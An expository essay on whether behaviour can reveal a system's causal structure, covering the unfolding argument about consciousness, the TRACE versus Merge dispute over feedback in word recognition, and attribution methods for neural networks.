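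The figure of 17 trials applies to a choice between these two networks, not to recurrence in general. He and colleagues also show that every recurrent network of this type has an unfolded twin with zero integrated information. The four-unit network's twin for two steps has 12 units. After one step, the twin's middle layer has the same probabilities as the recurrent network's units, so an experimenter comparing that layer with those units would find no difference. The experimenter could tell the networks apart by continuing to record the same physical units, because the recurrent network's units keep responding to its earlier states, while each layer of the twin carries the signal for only one step.

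### Same internal trajectories

Matching outputs leave much open. Requiring the internal states to match at each step as well is stricter, but the direction of influence can still differ.

Concurrency theory, the branch of computer science that studies processes running side by side, offers a simple case. Suppose event a updates the word unit and event b updates the letter unit. In one system, the two updates run in parallel on separate processors, and either may finish first. In another, they share a processor, which picks one update at random and finishes it before starting the other. In both systems, the log of completed updates will be either "a, b" or "b, a".

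But only the shared processor makes one update wait for the other. If it starts with a and someone stalls a halfway through, b never happens, whereas in the parallel system b still goes ahead. A more detailed log would also show the difference, because the two updates can overlap only in the parallel system. So whether two systems have the same sequence of events depends on what counts as one event.

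Comparing complete states instead of events does not avoid this problem, as Hanson and Walker (2020) show in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*. They designed two circuits for a tollbooth that lifts its barrier after eight quarters. Each circuit cycles through eight states, A to H, advancing one state with each coin. Each stores its state in three bits, and the circuits differ only in which bit pattern represents each state.

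| State | Circuit with feedback | Circuit without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| A | 000 | 000 |
| B | 110 | 100 |
| C | 010 | 010 |
| D | 101 | 110 |
| E | 111 | 001 |
| F | 011 | 101 |
| G | 001 | 011 |
| H | 100 | 111 |

The circuit without feedback is an ordinary binary counter with its least significant bit written first. The first bit changes with every coin. The second changes when the first is 1, and the third changes when the first two are both 1. Each bit depends only on itself and the bits before it.

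In the other circuit, the first and third bits influence each other. The first bit changes to 1 when the state is 010 but stays at 0 when it is 011, so it depends on the third. The third bit changes when the state is 010 but not when it is 110, so it depends on the first. Hanson and Walker calculated that this circuit's integrated information is above zero in all eight states, while the ordinary counter's is always zero.

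The circuits produce the same outputs and always go through corresponding internal states in the same order. As with programs A and B, the difference between them shows up when one part of a state is changed on its own. Flipping the first bit in state B changes 110 to 010 in the circuit with feedback, which moves it ahead to state C. In the ordinary counter, the same flip changes 100 to 000, which moves it back to state A.

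Hanson and Walker place the two circuits in a hierarchy of descriptions. The top level lists only the eight states and the order in which they occur. The next level gives each state its pattern of bits, which fixes how each bit depends on the others. The bottom level specifies the logic gates, and an engineer can build the same dependencies from AND, OR and NOT gates or from NAND gates alone. The bit patterns determine the direction of influence between bits, which is undefined at the top level and does not change with the choice of gates. This fits the view that direction belongs to the algorithm, provided the algorithm includes how the system encodes its states.

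Comparing the parts one by one would fix the tollbooth problem, but only for someone who can record every part. He and colleagues studied five-unit networks in which every unit reads all the others and two units are hidden from the experimenter. Each unit has a fidelity, which is 1 if the unit never makes errors and 0 if it ignores its inputs. If the network starts from a known state, recordings of the other three units depend on the hidden units' fidelities only through their product. Hidden fidelities of 0.40 and 0.80 therefore give the same recordings as 0.50 and 0.64, however long the experimenter records.

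A single intervention that sets one hidden unit is enough to distinguish the networks, which have the same connections but with different strengths. In the case He and colleagues calculated, the probability of any outcome then differs between the networks by at most 0.018, so an experimenter would need many trials to detect the difference. Even so, the example shows that intervention provides information that longer recordings cannot.

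### Same responses to intervention

The strictest standard counts two systems as equivalent only if they respond alike when someone sets their internal variables. By this standard, programs A and B are not equivalent, and neither are the two tollbooth circuits. Applying the standard requires deciding which interventions to compare, and unfolded networks show that the verdict can depend heavily on that decision.

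Kanai and Ma developed a version of this standard for theories of consciousness. Their earlier work identified a system's states by the outputs they would produce for every possible sequence of future inputs. By that criterion, a recurrent network, an unfolded one and a complete lookup table all count as the same. Under their new criterion, two states are equivalent only if they would also give the same internal readings under every admissible intervention and every future input. Two systems match only if their states, interventions and readings can be paired one-to-one in a way that preserves all these responses.

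They argue that the unfolded network fails. In the two-unit network, one can hold y at 0 for the whole run by acting on a single unit. In the unfolded network, successive copies play y's role, so no single unit corresponds to y. The table shows the outputs for the same inputs as before.

| Intervention | Outputs at steps 0 to 3 |
|---|---|
| None, in either network | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Recurrent: hold y at 0 throughout | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
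| Unfolded: set only the step-1 copy of y to 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Unfolded: set every copy of y to 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

An experimenter must act on several units of the unfolded network at once to reproduce the effect of one clamp in the recurrent network. A lookup table has no counterpart to that clamp, because it stores only outputs and nothing in it corresponds to x or y.

The result depends on counting a lasting clamp as one intervention. If the experimenter instead sets y to 0 only at step 1 and then releases it, the recurrent network outputs 0, 0, 0, 1, as the unfolded network does when its step-1 copy of y is set to 0. Every other momentary intervention also has the same effect in both networks, because they use the same rules from each step to the next. The networks are therefore equivalent for interventions on values at particular steps, but not for interventions on components that last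 across steps.

Kanai and Ma would say that a system's physical organization determines which interventions are admissible. This standard is reasonable for brains, where an experimenter may silence the same group of cells for a whole trial. Someone interested only in the steps of a computation has less reason to adopt it.

The same choice affects the causal abstraction test. Program B failed to implement program A when their letter units were paired. The test succeeds if A's initial letter value is instead paired with the value in B's letter unit, and A's final letter value with the value in B's decision unit. Setting the word value, the initial letter value or the combined value then has the same consequences in both programs. The causal model of program A has separate variables for the letter unit's two values and does not require them to occupy one unit.

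A causal model whose variables are values at particular steps preserves claims such as "the word value influences the later letter value", but not the claim that the word unit changed an existing unit. To make the second claim, a modeller must also specify which values belong to the same component. Describing the tests that distinguish programs A and B in terms of "the letter unit" tacitly assumes such a grouping.

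A system has *physical recurrence* if activity returns to units that were active earlier. It has *algorithmic recurrence* if it repeatedly applies an operation to that operation's own results, whether or not it reuses any units. Unfolding removes physical recurrence but keeps algorithmic recurrence, since the copies for each step apply the same rules with the same weights. A lookup table has neither. Researchers who disagree about whether an unfolded network is feedforward may have different kinds of recurrence in mind.

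Spratling's two wirings likewise match or differ depending on whether the experimenter may silence the error units.

### The unfolding argument about consciousness

The use of unfolding is most contested in the science of consciousness. Some theories hold that a system's consciousness depends on its causal structure, not on what it does. The best known, integrated information theory, identifies consciousness with integrated information, which implies that a purely feedforward system is never conscious.

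In 2019 Doerig and colleagues used unfolding to argue that no experiment could support such theories. Hanson and Walker set out the reasoning as follows. Nobody can observe another system's consciousness directly, so scientists infer it from evidence such as what people report or whether they are asleep. Any system with feedback has a feedforward counterpart with the same input-output behaviour, so anyone who infers consciousness from behaviour must draw the same conclusion about both. But under integrated information theory, the system with feedback can be conscious and the feedforward one cannot, so the theory's prediction conflicts with the inference in at least one case.

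A defender of integrated information theory could refuse to infer consciousness from behaviour alone. Hanson and Walker argue that because the tollbooth circuits have the same outputs and matching internal states, only their bit patterns and the dependencies that come with them could justify calling one conscious and the other not. The theory calculates its prediction from those same facts. If scientists also used them to infer consciousness, the prediction and the evidence would always agree, so no result could count against the theory. Hanson and Walker conclude that the theory is false if scientists infer consciousness from behaviour, and untestable if they infer it from the details of the circuit.

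They propose that a measure of consciousness should stay the same under any change to a system that would not affect the evidence for its consciousness. One candidate measures complexity after converting every circuit into a feedforward form, and would give the two tollbooths the same score.

Kanai and Ma reply that unfolding establishes equivalence only in a system's inputs and outputs. It therefore counts against theories that define mental states by input and output, but not against theories that compare responses to internal interventions. Using their parity network, He and colleagues similarly conclude that the unfolding argument shows only that behaviour by itself cannot distinguish two implementations, since one recording from inside the network can.

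This correctly answers the claim that experiments cannot reveal causal structure. A scientist with access to the inside of a system can find out whether it has feedback, and needs only a modest number of trials when the alternatives are as well defined as the parity network and the chain. But this does not answer Hanson and Walker's objection, which concerns a later step. Once the scientist knows that only one of the systems has feedback, something must still connect that difference to consciousness, and the recording cannot do this. Kanai and Ma themselves leave the question open, claiming only that if consciousness depends on a lasting recurrent component, the unfolded network lacks something that matters.

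## The dispute over feedback in word recognition

When listeners hear a consonant midway between b and p before "eef", they usually report a b, because *beef* is a word and *peef* is not. Before "eace", they usually report a p, which makes *peace*. Psychologists call this the Ganong effect. They agree that knowledge of words affects which speech sounds people report, but since the 1980s they have disagreed about how. In some models, word units send activation back to the units for individual speech sounds, as program A's word unit did to its letter unit. In others, evidence from the sound and from knowledge of words is combined only at a later decision, as in program B.

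### TRACE, Merge and Shortlist B

James McClelland and Jeffrey Elman published TRACE in 1986. It applies the ideas of McClelland and Rumelhart's model of letter perception to speech. It has one layer of units for phonetic features (such as whether the vocal cords vibrate), one for phonemes (speech sounds such as b and p) and one for words. Features activate the phonemes that have them, phonemes activate the words that contain them, and words send activation back to their phonemes. Units within a layer inhibit one another if they represent rival interpretations of the same stretch of sound. The activations update repeatedly as the sound arrives. For the ambiguous consonant followed by "eef", the units for b and p start out about equally active. The unit for *beef* then becomes active and makes the b unit more active, which suppresses the p unit.

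Dennis Norris, James McQueen and Anne Cutler proposed Merge in 2000 to explain the same effect without feedback. Merge's phoneme units activate its word units but receive no activation from them. Both kinds of unit send activation to a separate set of phoneme *decision units*, which determine what the listener reports. The word unit for *beef* therefore raises the activation of the decision unit for b but does not affect the original phoneme unit.

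Some commentators objected that Merge's connection from word units to phoneme decision units is itself top-down. Norris, McQueen and Cutler (2000), in *Feedback on feedback on feedback*, replied that "top-down" does not refer to the direction of lines on a diagram. The decision units send nothing to the word units, so no information returns to a stage that helped to recognise the word. In their terms, Merge has *information interaction*, in which a system combines two kinds of knowledge, but not *process interaction*, in which two processes influence each other.

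This distinction clarifies Merge's central claim that the *prelexical* stage, the processing before the word level, works the same way whichever words are active. The Ganong effect cannot test this claim because, in Merge, people's reports come from the decision units.

Eight years later Norris and McQueen, in *Shortlist B*, replaced activations with probabilities. For each word wᵢ in the vocabulary, their model applies Bayes' rule:

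P(wᵢ | E) = P(E | wᵢ)P(wᵢ) / Σⱼ P(E | wⱼ)P(wⱼ)

E is the sound heard so far. P(wᵢ) is the word's *prior*, which depends on how common the word is. P(E | wᵢ) is the *likelihood*, the probability of E if the speaker is saying wᵢ. The sum covers every word in the vocabulary. Suppose *best* were four times as common as *pest*, and a listener heard a first sound that fitted b and p equally well. If no other word fitted, *best* would have a probability of 0.8.

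Shortlist B has no feedback during recognition. A companion model, Merge B, calculates each phoneme's probability by combining the evidence from the sound with knowledge of words, without changing that evidence.

### The case against feedback

Norris, McQueen and Cutler began by observing that a system already recognizes words as well as its input allows if it compares that input with every stored word and picks the best match. Sending activation from the words back to the phonemes therefore could not improve its choice of word.

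Norris, McQueen and Cutler (2016), in *Prediction, Bayesian inference and feedback in speech recognition*, extended this argument to expectations. Listeners expect some words more than others, and an *ideal observer*, a system that makes the best possible use of its information, accounts for this by multiplying priors by likelihoods. It needs the priors, but it can keep them at the word level. If the word level had already identified the spoken phoneme with certainty, sending that result down could make the phoneme level perfect too, but it would give the system no new information.

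Therefore, if people combine sounds and expectations as Bayes' rule requires, this is not evidence for or against top-down flow. The argument sets an upper limit on accuracy, which a network with feedback might also reach. It does not explain how a brain with slow and noisy components gets close to that limit.

Norris and colleagues reject only *activation feedback*, in which active words change the activity of phoneme units while the listener is still recognising the word. They accept that other kinds of feedback may be useful or even necessary.

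| Kind of feedback | What it does |
|---|---|
| Activation | Changes phoneme activity during recognition of the current word |
| Learning | Adjusts how the phoneme stage will classify later sounds |
| Attention | Changes how much processing a stage receives |
| Binding | Links a word to the particular sounds that make it up |
| Generative | Sends down a prediction for comparison with the input |

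The evidence for feedback is strongest in studies of learning. In some experiments, people hear a sound midway between f and s at the end of "gira–", where only f makes a word. They soon classify the same sound as f elsewhere, including in words they have not yet heard from that speaker. Knowledge of words has changed their prelexical processing, but the change could come after they have recognised *giraffe*. If so, intervening on the word unit would alter the phoneme stage's response to later words but not to the current one.

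Binding is the separate problem of linking a word to the phonemes that activated it. For example, the sounds of "hi dear" also contain *hide* and *ear*. A word unit that only receives activation does not record which sounds the activation came from, so Norris and colleagues argue that linking *dear* to its own phonemes requires communication in both directions between words and phonemes. Generative feedback might help when another voice partly masks the speech, because a listener who can predict the other voice can discount it.

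The claim that there is top-down flow in speech recognition could therefore be true of learning but false of activation. Magnuson, Mirman and colleagues (2018), in *Interaction in Spoken Word Recognition Models*, doubt that the brain keeps these functions so separate. They suggest that one set of connections from words to phonemes could support activation, attention and binding, and also act as a generative model. This is plausible, but the connections may not serve all of these functions even if they are able to.

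### Feedback that obeys Bayes' rule

Norris and colleagues also argued that activation feedback can do harm because it makes the system count the same evidence many times. Phonemes activate a word, the word activates the phonemes, and the phonemes activate the word again. With too much feedback, the system would perceive only its own predictions.

The WORK and WORD example shows how this happens. The correct odds for WORK are still 3 (from the context) × 2/3 (from the smudge) = 2. Suppose a word unit repeatedly multiplies the context's odds by the letter unit's current odds, and the letter unit multiplies the smudge's odds by the odds the word unit sends back.

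| Round | Word unit's odds | Probability of WORK | Letter unit's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 2/3 = 2 | 0.667 | 2/3 × 2 = 4/3 |
| 2 | 3 × 4/3 = 4 | 0.8 | 2/3 × 4 = 8/3 |
| 3 | 3 × 8/3 = 8 | 0.889 | 2/3 × 8 = 16/3 |

The system approaches certainty although no new evidence has arrived. This does not happen if each unit removes its own contribution from the messages it receives. The word unit's first message of 2 includes the letter unit's 2/3. The letter unit divides by 2/3 to get 3, the context's contribution alone, and then calculates 2/3 × 3 = 2. If the word unit also removes its own contribution from the letter unit's messages, both stay at 2.

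McClelland described a network of this kind in 2013. In a passage that Norris and colleagues quote, he conceded that the original interactive activation model may have distorted Bayesian computations, partly because its lower levels did not take out their own contribution. In 2014, McClelland, Mirman and colleagues proposed that the brain uses networks with connections in both directions to come close to optimal perception in real time. On this view, feedback is a way of carrying out Bayesian inference rather than an alternative to it.

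An earlier exchange had reached a similar result from behavioural data. TRACE's users often turn activations into response probabilities with the Luce choice rule, which gives response i the probability

e^(kaᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(kaⱼ),

where aᵢ is the activation of unit i and k is a constant. In 1989 Dominic Massaro objected that the resulting probabilities violate *logistic additivity*. This rule requires the effects of two sources of evidence to add up when one expresses them as logarithms of odds. In the reading example, the context contributes log 3 = 1.10 and the smudge log(2/3) = −0.41, and their sum is log 2 = 0.69. The context must contribute the same 1.10 whatever the smudge looks like.

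*Contra assertions, feedback improves word recognition* (Magnuson, Crinnion and colleagues, 2024) reports that McClelland in 1991 and Movellan and McClelland in 2001 accepted that Massaro was right about TRACE with the choice rule, but showed that the violation of additivity disappears if the modeller replaces that rule with random noise in the inputs or activations. An interactive network can then combine context and stimulus additively, as a feedforward one does. Additive data therefore fit both architectures, as expected given what is known about behavioural mimicry.

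These results largely ended the disagreement about what speech recognition computes. Norris and colleagues wrote in 2016 that both sides now regarded that computation as Bayesian. Norris and McQueen had already accepted that an interactive network might compute the same functions as Shortlist B.

### Simulations with and without feedback

Simulation can show whether feedback improves recognition in a particular network. Norris, McQueen and Cutler had relied on a 1998 simulation in which Frauenfelder and a colleague ran TRACE on 21 words, with feedback on and then off. About half the words reached the recognition threshold sooner without feedback.

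In 2018 Magnuson and colleagues repeated the comparison with many more words, using TRACE's original vocabulary of 211 and a new one of 907. They added random noise to every input element at every time step, using seven noise levels with standard deviations from 0 to 1.5. At each level they presented every word once with feedback and once without. They counted a response as correct only if TRACE gave the right word, and no other, a response probability above 0.5.

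The table shows how feedback affected recognition times when there was no noise.

| Vocabulary | Faster with feedback | Slower with feedback | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 211 words | 57% | 27% | 16% |
| 907 words | 38% | 36% | 25% |

The advantage in the larger vocabulary was very small, but in both vocabularies it grew with noise. At substantial noise levels, feedback sped up recognition of roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the words that TRACE recognised both with and without it. Feedback also raised accuracy by 5 to 20 percentage points, depending on the noise level. At the highest level, TRACE without feedback recognised none of the 211 words.

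Feedback slows the recognition of some words because it also helps their competitors. After the first two sounds of *clue*, the words *clock*, *clod* and *clot* are active as well. All three send feedback to the vowel they share, which is not yet in the input. Through that vowel they strengthen one another, and they inhibit *clue* until its own vowel arrives.

Norris, McQueen and Cutler (2018), in *Commentary on "Interaction in Spoken Word Recognition Models"*, replied that a benefit to TRACE does not imply a benefit to other models. TRACE's activations are not probabilities, so its choices are suboptimal and feedback can improve them. Shortlist B would gain nothing from feedback. The simulations support this reply. Without noise or feedback, TRACE recognised only 93 per cent of the 211 words, although a clean input should be enough to identify any word that has no exact soundalike.

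The reply also claimed more broadly that feedback in an optimal system with noisy input would amplify signal and noise alike and so achieve nothing. Norris and Cutler returned to this point in 2021 and suggested that the 2018 result arose because the simulations added noise only at the final decision. Magnuson and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the noise had in fact been in the input all along. They then repeated the simulations with a threshold on the activations instead of the Luce choice rule. At the highest noise level, with 2,120 trials for each strength of feedback, TRACE recognised 3 words without feedback, 37 with feedback at half its usual strength and 169 at full strength. Accuracy was only 8 per cent even at full strength, but the choice rule cannot explain the improvement with feedback.

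Their explanation depends on inhibition between units. Suppose the input is a noisy *tell*, which also partly activates *cat* and *load*. If *tell* has even a small lead, it inhibits the other two, which then send less feedback to their phonemes. This gives the phonemes of *tell* an advantage, which increases the word's lead in the next round. Feedback and inhibition together therefore amplify differences between words rather than everything. But the mechanism favours whichever word is ahead, so if noise has put the wrong word ahead, that word should benefit.

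Magnuson and colleagues also explain how feedback can help a system that already contains the best match. A listener has to decide when to respond, and a threshold rule triggers the response once the leading word is active enough. Feedback can raise the right word's activation above the threshold in the time available. This is compatible with the ideal observer argument, which concerns the best possible use of the input, not how a network with thresholds and limited time should achieve it. The simulations refute the claim that feedback does nothing useful in TRACE, but they cannot establish that the brain resembles TRACE.

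### A behavioural test that both sides accept

To find out whether words change the prelexical stage in people, psychologists need a response that depends on that stage and cannot come from combining evidence later. Compensation for coarticulation may provide one. Each sound in speech affects how the speaker pronounces the next, and listeners adjust for this. They tend to hear a consonant midway between t and k as k after an s, and as t after a "sh". Most researchers place this adjustment in the prelexical stage.

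In 1988 Elman and McClelland tested whether a word could trigger compensation for coarticulation, the adjustment listeners make for the effect of one speech sound on the next. They replaced the last sound of *Christmas* with one midway between s and "sh", so that listeners could identify it as s only by knowing the word. The next word was midway between *tapes* and *capes*. Listeners reported *capes* more often, as they would after a real s. When the same ambiguous sound completed *foolish*, they reported *tapes* more often.

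Merge's decision units cannot explain this result, because the word *Christmas* helps to identify its own last sound but not whether *tapes* or *capes* comes next. The experiment resembles reading program A's letter unit through a second process that has no access to the word unit, so it could distinguish models that the Ganong effect cannot.

Later results were mixed, and some attempts to replicate the effect failed. Pitt and McQueen showed in 1998 that the probability of one sound following another could produce the effect without any influence from words. In some experiments, knowledge of the word affected what people reported as its last sound but not how they identified the following consonant. This is hard to reconcile with TRACE, in which the same phoneme units should produce both effects. By 2016 Norris and colleagues considered the results from this method to be evidence against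 activation feedback.

In a 2021 study, Luthra and colleagues pointed out that few earlier experimenters had checked that their words could restore an ambiguous sound, and that their sounds could cause compensation, before combining the two. Magnuson and colleagues, some of whom took part in that study, report that the effect was robust with materials that passed both checks, even where the word and the probabilities of sound sequences favoured different answers. McQueen and two colleagues replied in 2023 that a combination of stimulus flaws, sequence probabilities and unknown factors could explain the effect. Luthra and colleagues called this explanation ad hoc. In a 2025 encyclopedia entry, *Speech Recognition*, McQueen describes feedback during recognition as still controversial but accepts the evidence for feedback in learning.

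The 2021 result is the best behavioural evidence for activation feedback, and if it holds up, Merge and Shortlist B are wrong as they stand. It would not exclude every feedforward model, because a modeller could build knowledge of longer sound sequences into the phoneme layer. Magnuson and colleagues calculated that a language with 40 phonemes would need 1,560 connections for pairs of sounds, a further 62,400 for triples and 2,496,000 more for sequences of four. A sequence long enough to identify the end of *Christmas* is also close to being a stored word, so such a model would avoid feedback from the word level by keeping much of its knowledge of words below that level.

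### Recordings from the brain

Norris and colleagues argue that the cortex's many feedback connections do not show whether the algorithm for word recognition uses feedback, because an algorithm without feedback might run on neurons connected in loops if the loops only help carry out one of its steps. Magnuson and colleagues object that anyone who dismisses neural evidence for this reason might have to dismiss behavioural evidence too, since behaviour also depends on details of the implementation.

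Norris and colleagues are right that the existence of feedback connections does not by itself settle the dispute. Their position is harder to defend against recordings of neural activity. If activity that represents a speech sound changes with the word a person perceives, and changes early enough to affect recognition, a feedforward account has to explain why.

One study that Magnuson and colleagues describe came close to this. The experimenters recorded directly from the surface of the cortex while people heard words in which noise replaced the sound that distinguishes *faster* from *factor*. People sometimes heard one word and sometimes the other. About 120 milliseconds after the stimulus began, the superior temporal gyrus, a region that processes speech sounds, responded as it did to a clear recording of the word they reported. Activity before the noise, largely in the left frontal lobe,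 predicted which word they would hear.

A response at 120 milliseconds is probably too early to come from a late decision. But the superior temporal gyrus may also process whole words, as Norris and colleagues pointed out when discussing an earlier brain-imaging study of the Ganong effect. If it does, its activity could reflect the word level of a feedforward model. The result is strongest as evidence against models in which expectations affect only the final report.

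Studies of reading avoid some of this uncertainty, because the earliest visual areas are in a well-known location and are not a plausible place to store words. Heilbron, Richter and colleagues (2020), in *Word contexts enhance the neural representation of individual letters*, scanned 34 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. Participants saw five-letter Dutch words or unpronounceable strings against a noisy background. The middle letter was always U or N and stayed the same throughout each 14-second trial of ten strings.

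The researchers trained a classifier on responses to a U or N shown alone, then used it to identify the middle letter from activity in the first two visual areas, V1 and V2. The classifier was correct 81.4 per cent of the time overall and did better for words than for nonwords (p = 0.008, effect size r = 0.52). A second method, which compared patterns of activity directly, gave a somewhat larger effect (r = 0.67). Neither overall response strength nor eye movements differed significantly between words and nonwords, so neither easily explains the advantage for words.

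Heilbron and colleagues also simulated the experiment with a version of McClelland and Rumelhart's model. Words improved the representation of the middle letter when the network had connections from words to letters and made no difference without them. The scans are therefore evidence against any model in which context affects only a decision outside the visual cortex. Program B is such a model if its early stage is taken to be V1 and V2.

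Heilbron and colleagues acknowledge that fMRI cannot separate early from late activity, so the improvement might have arisen more than 400 milliseconds after a string appeared. A reader might recognise the word first, then send a signal back that strengthens the memory of its letters. This would be top-down flow into the visual cortex, but it would not have helped the reader identify the word. Merge could accommodate this feedback by adding a signal that leaves the decision units after they have finished.

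The source of the signal is also uncertain. Letter information in the visual cortex correlated more strongly with activity in three language and reading areas when people saw words, but this does not show the direction of influence. Knowledge of common letter combinations, rather than whole words, might also produce the effect. Researchers would need a method with better time resolution to rule out late feedback. They could establish the source by disrupting one of the candidate areas and seeing whether the improvement disappears.

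Mlinarič, Grainger and colleagues (2026), in *Does the reading brain possess top-down connections from morphemes to letters?*, tested whether morphemes also send feedback to letters. A morpheme is the smallest unit of meaning, such as *farm* or *er* in *farmer*. If the brain generally sends feedback from larger units to their parts, a familiar prefix or suffix should make its own letters easier to identify.

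Two online experiments each tested 100 French readers. A nonword appeared for 100 milliseconds in the first experiment and 80 in the second, and an arrow then marked the position of one letter. Half the test items contained a real prefix or suffix, and each of these had a partner that differed by one letter. For example, *cojuste*, which has the prefix *co*, was paired with *sojuste*. Participants typed the marked letter in the first experiment and chose between two letters in the second.

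The prefixes and suffixes gave no detectable advantage in speed or accuracy. On an approximate Bayesian measure, the data favoured no effect by factors of about 50 and 80 in the first experiment and 97 and 65 in the second. Common letter combinations made the marked letter harder to identify, which suggests that the task was sensitive to the surrounding letters.

This result counts against both morpheme-to-letter feedback strong enough to help readers in this task and a version of Merge in which active morphemes contribute to decisions about letters. Either would have produced an advantage, so the result cannot distinguish feedback from late combination. Mlinarič and colleagues leave open whether morphemes have one-way connections or no separate representation at all.

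The result also does not extend to whole words. People identify letters more accurately in words than in random strings, and Mlinarič and colleagues take this *word superiority effect* as evidence of feedback from words to letters. But a system like Merge could also produce it. In the classic experiment, the reader briefly sees WORK and must choose between K and D. Both letters make a word, so knowing which strings are words is not enough to guess the answer. A reader who has recognised WORK could still infer the K from its spelling, without any change to the letter level.

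### Counting parts

Since the two sides had come to agree about the computation, and the evidence about wiring remained open to dispute, much of the argument was about which theory was simpler. Norris, McQueen and Cutler argued that word recognition requires information to flow from sounds to words but not back, so feedback is an extra component that a theory should include only if it is needed to explain the data.

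Magnuson and colleagues calculated that a simple interactive network with P phonemes and W words needs P + W units, while Merge needs 2P + W because it has a second set of phoneme units for decisions. With three phonemes and four words, the interactive network needs 7 units and Merge needs 10. Merge also needs P more connections. Norris and colleagues had answered a similar objection in 2000 by saying that every model needs some way to make decisions, and that Merge only looks more complex because its decision mechanism is explicit.

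In 2018 Norris and colleagues added that TRACE itself does very badly when models are compared by their number of units. It needs a separate unit for each word at each moment the word might begin, so 211 words and 33 possible starting moments require 6,963 word units. They proposed counting free parameters instead, and reported 7 for Merge B and 16 for the original Merge. The comparison may favour probabilities over activations, but it is no reason to prefer a feedforward model to an interactive one, because neither version of Merge has activation feedback.

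Each count depends on what the modeller chooses to include, and none measures how many neurons or connections the brain would need. A preference for fewer parts is also a poor guide to the brain, which already has extensive feedback connections and, as both sides accept, uses some of them for learning. Simplicity could reasonably decide between two models that predict the same data, but TRACE and Merge make different predictions about the consonant that follows *Christmas*.

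## Rewriting a neural network without changing its output

Unlike psychologists, researchers who study artificial neural networks can replace a network with a different one that gives the same output for every input, then check which causal claims still hold.

### Two networks for the larger of two numbers

Many artificial networks use a unit called a ReLU, which passes on a positive input unchanged and otherwise outputs zero. For example, ReLU(2) = 2 and ReLU(−2) = 0. Each of these networks has two inputs and one such unit between the inputs and the output:

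- The x₁-based network computes x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).
- The x₂-based network computes x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Both networks output the larger of x₁ and x₂. The x₁-based network starts from x₁ and adds the amount by which x₂ exceeds it, if any. The x₂-based network does the same with x₁ and x₂ swapped. For the inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, the hidden unit's value is 2 in the x₁-based network and 0 in the x₂-based network. The table shows each network's output under several interventions.

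| Intervention | x₁-based network | x₂-based network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| Remove the hidden unit (hold it at 0) | 1 | 3 |
| Raise x₁ to 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Raise x₁ to 2 and hold the hidden unit at its old value | 4 | 3 |

"The hidden unit raised the output from 1 to 3" is true of the x₁-based network and false of the x₂-based one. For the inputs 3 and 1, it is the other way round. The last row shows a second difference. In the x₁-based network, x₁ connects directly to the output, but an equal and opposite effect through the hidden unit normally cancels its direct effect. In the x₂-based network, x₁ can affect the output only through the hidden unit, which is off.

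### Credit for the inputs

An *attribution method* divides the credit for a network's output among its inputs, such as the pixels of a picture. It usually compares the input with a neutral *baseline*, such as a black picture. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed that every such method should satisfy the axiom of *implementation invariance*, which requires it to assign the same credit in any two networks that give equal outputs for all inputs.

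Their own method, *integrated gradients*, satisfies the axiom. It moves the input in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x and averages the gradient along the way. The credit for input i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where f is the function that the network computes and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The credits always add up to the difference between the output at x and the output at x′.

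For the two networks above, take (0, 0) as the baseline and (1, 3) as the input. Points on the line between them have the form (α, 3α), so x₂ is larger everywhere except at the baseline. A small change in x₁ therefore has no effect on the output, and a small change in x₂ changes the output by the same amount, so the gradients are 0 and 1. Both networks give x₁ a credit of 1 × 0 = 0 and x₂ a credit of 3 × 1 = 3. In the x₁-based network, the gradient for x₁ is zero because the direct path contributes 1 and the path through the hidden unit contributes −1, while in the x₂-based network it is zero because the hidden unit is off.

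More than one method satisfies the axiom. Another approach, based on the Shapley value from economics, switches the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages each input's effect on the output over every order. Switching x₁ before x₂ gives x₁ a credit of 1 and x₂ a credit of 2, while the opposite order gives them 0 and 3. The averages are 0.5 and 2.5. This method also satisfies the axiom, because it uses only the function's outputs, but it gives different credits from integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues found a similar difference for a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, and thought that preferring one answer was somewhat subjective.

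Some methods break the axiom because they assign credit unit by unit. If a function rises and then levels off, the plain gradient at the actual input is zero, so the input gets no credit for the rise. DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation avoid this problem by working backwards through the network and using, at each unit, roughly the total change in the unit's output from the baseline divided by the total change in its input. But this ratio depends on how the network divides the function into units.

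An example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows the problem. One network subtracts 1 late, and the other subtracts it early:

- late: ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- early: ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks compute the same function, because the inputs to their final units differ only when x₁ is below 1, and both networks then output 0. When the input changes from the baseline (0, 0) to (3, 1), both outputs rise from 0 to 1. In the late network, the final unit's input goes from −1 to 1 while its output goes from 0 to 1, so the ratio of output change to input change is 1/2. This ratio applies to both x₁ and x₂, so x₁ gets 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 and x₂ gets −1 × 1/2 = −0.5. In the early network, the final unit's ratio is 1, but the unit that reads x₁ has a ratio of 2/3, because its input goes from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2. The 2/3 applies only to x₁, so x₁ gets 3 × 2/3 = 2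 and x₂ gets −1. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both networks.

The ratios would multiply correctly in a single chain of units, but problems arise when a unit combines several inputs, as the final unit does here.

### Where the axiom helps and where it gets in the way

The axiom makes sense for questions about inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues applied their method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. A doctor may want to know which part of the photograph led to the grade. Training from different random starting values can produce different weights that compute the same function, and the doctor would not want the answer to depend on which weights it produced. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) similarly argues that without the axiom, the credits may carry information about the architecture.

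Researchers studying mechanism want that information. A method that obeys the axiom must treat the x₁-based and x₂-based networks alike, so it cannot show that removing the hidden unit matters in only one of them. It also could not distinguish programs A and B in the reading example, because it would give the context and the smudge the same credit in both programs and leave out the letter unit. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not addressed the logic a network uses.

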